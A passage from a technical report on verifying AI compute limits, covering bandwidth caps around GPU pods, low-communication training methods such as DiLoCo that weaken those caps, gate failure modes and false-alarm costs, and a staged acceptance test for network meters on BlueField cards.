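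They also consider an operator that spreads one very large model over 128 pods by pipeline parallelism, where the pods exchange intermediate results instead of gradients. If each token needs 5,000 16-bit values, the cap lets through 12.5 tokens per second. Even with 100-fold compression, training would run at 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

A cap on outside traffic cannot stop a pod from training a model by itself. A pod of 128 H100 GPUs running at 40 percent of their rated speed would perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months, and 10²⁵ in a little over six years. A pod of this size is therefore too large to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in one treaty proposal that Rahman analyzes, but it could help enforce a limit of 10²⁵ or more.

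### Training that needs less communication

The main objection to bandwidth caps is that training can work with much less communication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that recent work from Google DeepMind, which reduced this communication about a hundredfold, undermines the premise of such caps.

The work belongs to a family of methods called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their parameter changes. Exchanging these changes every 30 steps instead of every step reduces the traffic 30-fold, and compressing the changes reduces it further.

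These methods now work for fairly large models. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over the ordinary internet, with each participant using at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the method, up to 20 copies of the model trained at once and exchanged updates every 30 steps. Rahman reports that the updates were compressed 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and that the chips spent 94.5 percent of their time computing.

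In Google's version, the groups don't have to wait for each other. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated a 5-billion-parameter model spread over eight data centers. Ordinary data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, while their method needed 0.84. In separate real training runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters, the method's results were close to those of ordinary training.

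*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States with 2 to 5 gigabits per second of bandwidth. It reports that the run was more than 20 times as fast as conventional methods, but calls this comparison somewhat contrived because nobody had reserved enough bandwidth for the conventional run.

Blocking only some of the exchanges may not work for long either. DiLoCo can become unstable if exchanges fail. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the single global exchange with partial ones that keep the copies of the model similar, and reports better tolerance of communication failures.

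A cap of 1 gigabit per second would therefore no longer prevent large-scale training. Compressing the 140 gigabytes in the earlier example 146-fold leaves just under 1 gigabyte, which takes about 8 seconds to send at that rate.

Scher and Thiergart, however, set their cap of 1 megabit per second with such methods in mind. They assumed that operators could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, reducing traffic 10,000-fold in total. Even then, training the Llama model would need about 105 megabits per second, roughly 100 times the cap. The published results have not reached that reduction. If Covenant-72B's savings multiply, its traffic fell about 4,400-fold.

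In the same run, each participant downloads the compressed updates of all the others. With 20 participants and a model of about 70 billion parameters, that is 18 gigabytes per exchange, which would take 40 hours under the cap of 1 megabit per second. By calculation, a pod of 128 H100s would finish its computation between exchanges in under two minutes. A central server that combined the updates could shorten the download, but uploading a single update would still take two hours. The operator could train for much longer between exchanges, but the copies of the model might then drift apart.

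Rahman's objection is about enforcement. He models a developer that hides its chips in many small sites, each with at most the computing power of 16 H100s, and links them over the internet. The table shows his estimates of the cheapest hardware for a training run of 10²⁵ operations.

| Bandwidth per site | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 100 Mb/s | 34 | $30.7 million |
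| 30 Mb/s | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mb/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

He concludes that caps would not stop such a developer, because fast internet connections are cheap and no government could check every subscriber. Delaying the traffic would not help either, since sending the updates takes far longer than any normal delay. He recommends tracking chips and rewarding whistleblowers instead.

This argument against capping the public internet is convincing, but it does not apply to a registered data center where the verifier controls the equipment around each pod. There, his figures support a low cap, since the cost rises more than 200-fold as bandwidth falls from 1 gigabit to 10 megabits per second, and Scher and Thiergart's cap is ten times lower still. The increase would probably be smaller for pods of 128 chips, because they have eight times the computing power of his sites. A run would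 therefore need fewer copies of the model and lose less efficiency in combining them. His figures are also extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies.

A change in how companies train models could weaken the cap more than better compression would. Scher and Thiergart point out that a developer might use most of its computing power to generate synthetic training data and only a little to update the model. Generating data is ordinary serving, which the cap is meant to allow. Rahman thinks reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, is also easier to spread over many sites than the initial training. If training shifted in these ways, a verifier would have to check what the pods generate, which a bandwidth limit cannot do.

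### When the gate fails

Every gate eventually fails, so its designer has to decide in advance whether it will then let all traffic through (fail open) or none (fail closed).

A gate that lets traffic through when it fails protects the training job but gives the operator a reason to break it. A 400-gigabit link that is open for one minute can carry 3 terabytes, or 21 copies of the 140-gigabyte gradients. The gate would need a sealed recorder with its own power supply to log each opening, and the two sides would have to agree on how much open time is acceptable.

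Failing closed removes this loophole but interrupts training more often. If each gate fails on average once in 500,000 hours, or 57 years, a cluster with 10,000 gates has a failure about every 50 hours. At the rate Meta reported, the cluster's own hardware would fail about ten times as often, so the gates would increase interruptions by about 10 percent.

A safer option for an admission gate is to keep its last approved list. Running jobs continue, and no undeclared connection can open. This works only if the rules stay in the eSwitch after the program that installed them crashes, which a designer would have to test.

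Whether a gate should fail open or closed also depends on what it protects. Failing closed suits a bandwidth cap around a pod that serves users, since a fault stops only that pod and the operator can send requests to others. Failing open and recording the gap is usually better on the links of a declared training run, because one closed gate can stop the whole job.

Petrie and Aarne consider visible traces of tampering enough for checking how a chip was used in the past. For chips that must keep following a rule in the future, even if their owner openly breaks the agreement, they propose an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when it detects tampering. A false alarm would destroy an H100, which costs about $25,000 by Rahman's figures.

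#### What a false alarm costs

A gate that works as designed can also stop a permitted job by mistake. In a synchronous job, where all the chips wait for each other at every step, one such mistake leaves the entire cluster idle.

A cut-off affects a training job much like a hardware failure, so simulations in the Decoupled DiLoCo paper suggest how much work it would disrupt. With 150,000 chips that each fail once a year, a chip fails about every three and a half minutes. An ordinary synchronous job then spends only 72 percent of its time on useful work, so each failure wastes about one minute of the whole cluster's time. If the job can continue with fewer chips after a short reorganization, the figure rises to 88 percent. If the job is divided into eight groups that train independently, it rises to 98 percent. Training in independent groups, which weakens bandwidth caps, would therefore also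 limit the harm from a false alarm, because only one group would stop.

One minute is optimistic because the simulation assumes that the cluster reorganizes itself within tens of seconds. If restarting instead took 10 minutes and the job had to repeat 15 minutes of work done since its last checkpoint, one false alarm on 10,000 GPUs would waste about 4,200 GPU-hours.

Petrie and Aarne ask that false alarms be rare but do not say how rare. A 1 percent limit on the slowdown would allow 7.2 hours of lost time in a 30-day month, or 17 false alarms of 25 minutes each. If each of the 10,000 cards has its own gate, each gate can raise a false alarm only about once in 48 years. A gate that makes one decision per second could then raise a false alarm no more than once in 1.5 billion decisions. If each false alarm took only one minute, each gate could still raise one only about every two years.

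A simple address-based rule might meet this standard because it gives the same result every time. The workload classifiers tested so far fall far short of it. The best ones mislabel 1 percent or more of what they classify, and they make a new decision every few seconds. A suspicious result should therefore lead to a question for the operator or an inspection, and people should decide whether to cut off the job.

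## Testing whether a meter slows a real cluster

Even if a meter should not slow training in theory, it has to be tested on real traffic by comparing the same cluster with the meter on and off. Companies have published speeds for similar services on network cards, but they usually don't report the speed without the service.

### Published measurements of services on BlueField-3

NVIDIA publishes guides for setting up services on BlueField-3 cards, and each ends with a short performance test between two servers. *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN Service v26_4* (2026) covers a service that makes the card act as a router. *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) adds Argus, a security program that runs on the card and searches the server's memory for signs of an attack. *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* (2025) covers a service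 that divides a cluster into isolated virtual networks.

| | Routing | Routing and Argus | Virtual networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ports per server | Two of 200 Gb/s | Two of 200 Gb/s | One of 200 Gb/s |
| Data per packet | 4,096 bytes | 4,096 bytes | 1,024 bytes |
| Queue pairs in the bandwidth test | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Throughput with 1 MB messages | 179 Gb/s | 179 Gb/s | 236 Gb/s |
| Typical latency | 3.7 µs | 3.7 µs | 13.8 µs |
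| 99th-percentile latency | 30 µs | 30 µs | 30 µs |
| Run without the service | No | No | No |

Without that last run, nobody can tell how much of any shortfall the service caused. In the routing test, throughput was about 230 gigabits per second for messages of 16 to 256 kilobytes, but about 180 for messages of 1 megabyte or more. Losing a fifth of throughput on large messages would badly hurt a training job, but the cause could be the routing service, the servers' settings or an uneven split of four connections between two ports.

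The Argus figures don't help either. They match the routing figures to the last digit, including the packets' starting sequence numbers, so both guides must show the same run. The throughput in the virtual network test is higher than the 200-gigabit port in NVIDIA's description can carry, so some traffic probably used a second port.

The test with the virtual network had 10 microseconds more typical latency, far above the disturbance budget's limit of 1 microsecond. The virtual network may not be the cause, because the two tests also used different software versions and different kinds of connection between server and card. Each latency test was also very small, with only 20,000 reads of 2 bytes, which took about a tenth of a second in the routing test.

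Wahlgren, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs*, did include a baseline. They wrote a program that bundles small messages and forwards them to other servers, then moved it from the server's processor to the Arm cores of a BlueField-3. They tested five scientific applications on two servers with 100-gigabit links. Three ran 1.13 to 1.55 times as fast as before, one hardly changed, and one slowed to 0.83 times its original speed.

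The applications that gained most did a lot of work on the server's processor, and the move freed that processor for them. A meter takes no work off the server, so a training job would get only the slowdown. That slowdown came mainly from the card's memory. Performance fell by 17 percent when Wahlgren and colleagues ran a second, memory-intensive program on one Arm core, while extra traffic between server and card made no significant difference.

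They also found that the Arm cores loaded 153 gibibytes from main memory while running one application, compared with 0.24 gibibytes on a server processor. The server's network card puts arriving data directly into the processor's cache, but the BlueField-3 apparently does not do this for its Arm cores. This contradicts the earlier suggestion that programs on these cores could avoid main memory by working from cache, and it makes a meter that sends every packet through them look even less promising. BlueField-4 may have the same weakness, because its Arm cores are the type used in NVIDIA's Grace processor, and a Grace server with a separate network card also did not put arriving data directly into cache.

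The same service on the same card helped one application and hurt another, so an acceptance test has to include the operator's own training job.

### Vendors' claims about security services

Several companies say their security services run on AI servers with no loss of speed, but they have published no comparison with the service turned off. Cisco (2026) announced in March that its firewall would run on BlueField cards. It claims that the firewall works at 400 gigabits per second "with no performance tradeoff", and planned a general release for the last quarter of 2026. The firewall is for front-end networks, which do not carry the gradients. SME Channels' *Fortinet delivers isolated infra acceleration for AI factory with NVIDIA* contains a similar claim about a firewall on BlueField-3, also without figures.

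Tech Field Day, which hosts presentations by technology companies, reports a claim closer to metering. Cisco's Javed Asghar said the BlueField card could send a record of every packet on 800-gigabit links. If each record took 50 bytes, one direction of a full link with large packets would produce about 10 gigabits of records per second. A cluster with thousands of links would need a second network to collect them.

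NVIDIA introduced Scale-In in August 2026, according to Albertson. Scale-In includes ASTRA, the feature that might let a verifier install its rules on ConnectX-9 cards. NVIDIA says BlueField-4 can process north-south traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second. For east-west traffic, BlueField-4 only sets the rules and collects the readings, while the ConnectX-9 cards apply the rules to the packets. Each compute tray in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system has 6.4 terabits per second of east-west bandwidth, and none of that traffic has to pass through BlueField-4.

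ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes an NVIDIA chart in which total bandwidth grows in proportion to the number of network cards. This is good evidence that the cards do not slow each other down, but the chart could still show a straight line if the rules slowed every card by 2 percent.

### An acceptance test in five stages

Khashab and colleagues' evaluation of Spectrum-X is a good model for an acceptance test. They tested simple RDMA transfers, then collectives, then model training, and ran tests alone, with competing traffic and with broken links. A meter test can follow the same order and include every run both with and without the meter.

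| Stage | What to run | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | All the tests below, without the meter | Every measurement below, and how much it varies between repeats |
| 2. Point-to-point RDMA | Transfers between pairs of servers, in both directions | Goodput, tail latency, retransmissions, discarded packets |
| 3. Collectives | AllReduce and all-to-all, from kilobytes to gigabytes | Median and 99th-percentile completion time, goodput of the slowest card, pause frames |
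| 4. Training | The operator's own job | Step time, goodput, retransmissions, pause frames, discarded packets |
| 5. Stress | Training with congestion, broken links and rule changes | All of the above, recovery time, gaps in the meter's record |

#### Baseline

For the baseline, the tester must remove the metering rules completely, because a rule takes up time in the card even when nobody reads its counts. If the meter is a separate box, the tester should replace it with a plain cable. Repeating each test several times shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

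The tester also needs access to the card's counters. In the "zero-trust" mode that NVIDIA's guides use, the server cannot read them, so the tester has to collect the readings from the card's own processors.

#### Point-to-point RDMA

NVIDIA's DOCA Perftest is a tool for this stage. Its basic example sends 64-kilobyte messages for 10 seconds, which is about 120 million large packets at 400 gigabits per second. That is too few to check the budget's limit of one lost packet in a billion on classic RoCE. A tester who sees no losses in 3 billion packets can be 95 percent confident that the meter's loss rate is below that limit. Sending that many packets takes just over four minutes on a full 400-gigabit link and about two on a full 800-gigabit one.

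The settings must stay the same in every run. A reply in *How to configure the BF3 DPU to support line-rate RDMA*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, recommends raising the number of queue pairs from 1 to 16 and the queue depth from 128 to 1,024 to get closer to full speed. Changing these settings between runs could hide a slowdown or create one. The type of operation matters too, because NVIDIA's tool measures one-way latency for sends but round-trip latency for writes.

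Latency tests should run while other transfers fill the link, as in Khashab and colleagues' tests, because a meter may add delay only when it is busy. The tests also need many more messages than NVIDIA's guides used, because delays that affect only one message in 10,000 matter in a large cluster. A test with 20,000 messages would typically contain only two such delays, while one with a million would contain about 100.

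#### Collectives

Message size can change the result a lot. Khashab and colleagues cut the capacity of some links and ran an all-to-all exchange. With messages below about 4 megabytes, bandwidth fell to as little as 75 percent of normal, because the cards had no time to move traffic to better links. With messages of 32 megabytes or more, it stayed above 90 percent, so a test that used only large messages would have missed most of the loss.

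Average goodput can also hide a single slow card. When one card delays a collective, the healthy cards alternate between running at full speed and waiting, while the slow card never reaches its link's full speed. Khashab and colleagues find slow cards by plotting how often each card runs at each speed.

#### Training

The metered and unmetered training steps should use the same servers, software and data. During the metered steps, the whole metering system must be running, including the programs that read the counters and send them to the verifier, because these programs can slow training more than the rules in the card. While setting up a cluster, Khashab and colleagues noticed occasional drops in training speed. Network readings taken at very short intervals showed sudden dips in bandwidth, which they traced to a background program that periodically used too much of the system's resources.

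An operator that opposes metering could cheat by slowing its own job during the metered steps, so the verifier should check any slowdown against the network measurements. If steps take 2 percent longer but goodput, latency and packet loss have not changed, the meter's rules probably did not cause the slowdown.

#### Stress

Congestion slows training even without a meter, so the tester should check whether the meter makes the slowdown worse. Useful stress tests include sending from many servers to one, running a second job on the same switches and unplugging a cable. The tester should also add and remove rules during training, restart the metering program and open as many connections as the meter is supposed to track. A run with 256-byte packets would show what happens if an uncooperative operator switches to small packets.

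A gate also needs a test for false alarms. Asghar describes using Cisco's firewall in a monitoring mode before letting it block anything. A gate could likewise start by logging the traffic it would have blocked. A month's log from 10,000 cards should contain no more than about 17 false alarms to stay within the limit calculated earlier.

### How many training steps to measure

Step times vary even when nothing has changed, so a small slowdown shows up only in the average of many steps. Let *σ* be the normal variation in step time (its standard deviation) and *δ* the smallest slowdown the test should detect. The number of steps needed with the meter, and again without it, is

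*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*/*δ*)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a slowdown of size *δ*. If step time varies by 1 percent and the test should detect a slowdown of 0.2 percent, *n* is about 392.

| Slowdown to detect | Steps in each condition, 1% variation | Steps in each condition, 3% variation |
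|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 141 |
| 0.5% | 63 | 565 |
| 0.2% | 392 | 3,530 |
| 0.1% | 1,570 | 14,100 |

The meter should pass only if the whole range of plausible slowdowns lies below the agreed limit. Failing to detect a slowdown is not enough, because a test with ten steps would rarely detect anything. With 392 steps in each condition, the 95 percent range extends about 0.14 percentage points on either side of the measured value. If the measured slowdown is 0.3 percent, the range reaches about 0.44 percent, so the meter would meet a limit of 1 percent but not one of 0.4 percent.

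#### Why the meter should go on and off in blocks

The formula assumes that the steps are independent, but successive training steps usually resemble each other. A hot server or a busy neighboring job can slow hundreds of steps in a row, and each of those steps adds little new information. If *r* is the correlation between one step and the next, and it fades steadily with distance, *n* steps are worth only about

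*n* × (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, the test would need about 3,530 steps in each condition instead of 392.

Slow changes in the cluster's speed cause a worse problem. Suppose the tester runs the job without the meter in the morning and with it in the afternoon, and the cluster slows by 0.5 percent as the building warms up. The tester would wrongly attribute the slowdown to the meter, and measuring more steps would only make that conclusion look more certain.

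The tester could run 100 steps with the meter off, 200 with it on, and 100 with it off again, so that a steady slowdown in the cluster would affect both conditions equally. The tester should choose at random whether each group of 400 steps starts with the meter on or off, so that regular events such as saving checkpoints do not always fall in the same condition. The first few steps after each switch should be recorded separately, because installing the rules may itself disturb the job.

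The tester then compares the average of each 100-step block with that of its neighbor. If the differences between neighbors normally vary by 0.3 percent, the same calculation without the factor of 2 gives 18 pairs of blocks. About 20 would be safer, because a small sample gives a rough estimate of the variation. Twenty pairs take 4,000 steps, or about 45 minutes at the 667 milliseconds per step of the DeepSeek-V3 job in NVIDIA's tests.

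### What a failed test looks like

The pattern of the measurements often indicates the cause. The causes in this table are based on the hardware tests described earlier and on how RDMA responds to problems.

| Sign when the meter is on | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput falls to a few percent or less, and the Arm cores are busy | The card is sending packets to the Arm cores instead of handling them in the eSwitch | Compare packet counts in the eSwitch and on the Arm cores |
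| Throughput falls only with small packets | The card has reached its packet-rate limit | Increase the packet size at the same data rate |
| Throughput falls as rules are added, even with large packets | Packets pass through too many chained tables | Put the same rules in one or two tables |
| Some packets take 100 milliseconds or more | The card's first table is nearly full | Move rules to a later table |
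| The card discards packets during bursts | A buffer is full because the meter is slower than the link | Send shorter bursts at the same speed |
| The card or box sends more pause frames | The meter is accepting packets too slowly | Replace the meter with a plain cable, or remove its rules |
| Retransmissions rise, but no device discards packets | The meter is changing the order of packets | Compare sequence numbers before and after the meter |
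| Bandwidth dips at regular intervals | A program is reading counters too often or using too much of the server | Change the interval and see if the dips move |
| Training is normal, but the meter's record has gaps | New samples are overwriting old ones | Enlarge the buffer or collect samples more often |

Several causes can appear together, so the tester should first look for the earliest change in the record. A card that sends packets to its Arm cores, for example, will probably also fill its buffers and send pause frames. XenoFlow slowed drastically when packets went to an Arm core by mistake, but Haryachyy's filter ran on all the Arm cores and kept up with a 100-gigabit link. A meter that wrongly sends packets to the Arm cores might therefore pass on a slow link and fail on a fast one.

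### Why a small test can miss problems in a large cluster

The more cards take part in a collective, the more likely it is that one very slow message will hold it up. Suppose a meter delays one message in 10,000 by 250 microseconds and leaves the rest alone. If *N* cards each send one message per round and all of them must arrive before the next round starts, the chance that a round contains at least one late message is

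1 − 0.9999ᴺ

| Cards | Rounds with a late message | Average delay per round |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.4 µs |
| 256 | 2.5% | 6 µs |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 24 µs |
| 10,000 | 63% | 158 µs |

In a test with 16 cards, this meter's delay would stay below the 1-microsecond limit, so the meter would probably pass. With 10,000 cards, the delay would be more than 150 times the limit. The calculation assumes that delays occur at random and that all the cards wait for each other in every round. Many collectives involve smaller groups of cards, so the real effect could be weaker.

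The timing of the meters' pauses also matters. If the metering programs on 10,000 cards each held up traffic for 100 microseconds once per second, at random moments, at least one card would be holding up traffic 63 percent of the time. If they all paused traffic at the same moment, this would fall to 0.01 percent. A verifier should therefore synchronize the meter readings across the cluster, which also makes them easier to compare.

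A small cluster can still provide much of the evidence. If 16 cards each send a million messages, a delay that affects one message in 10,000 will appear about 1,600 times, and the tester can calculate its effect on a larger job. But some problems arise only in large clusters, where cards may need more rules and connections, and traffic crosses more layers of switches.

Khashab and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They built test clusters of about 1,000 GPUs to imitate larger ones, then used a simulator that they regularly check against real clusters. One simulation gave each of 256,000 GPUs four network links, which failed at a rate typical of a bad period. When the cards took up to 10 milliseconds to move traffic off a broken link, the 99th-percentile completion time of collectives rose by 20 percent. At 100 milliseconds it rose by 53 percent, and at 300 milliseconds by 260 percent.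 Links fail so rarely in a small cluster that testers might not notice a meter slowing this recovery unless they broke links on purpose.

The safest approach is to install the meters in stages and repeat the training test each time, ending with the whole cluster. If the meter slowed training by 1 percent, the 45-minute test would delay the job by about 13 seconds, plus any time spent switching the meter on and off. That delay is short enough that the operator and verifier could repeat the test after every update to the card's software or the metering rules.
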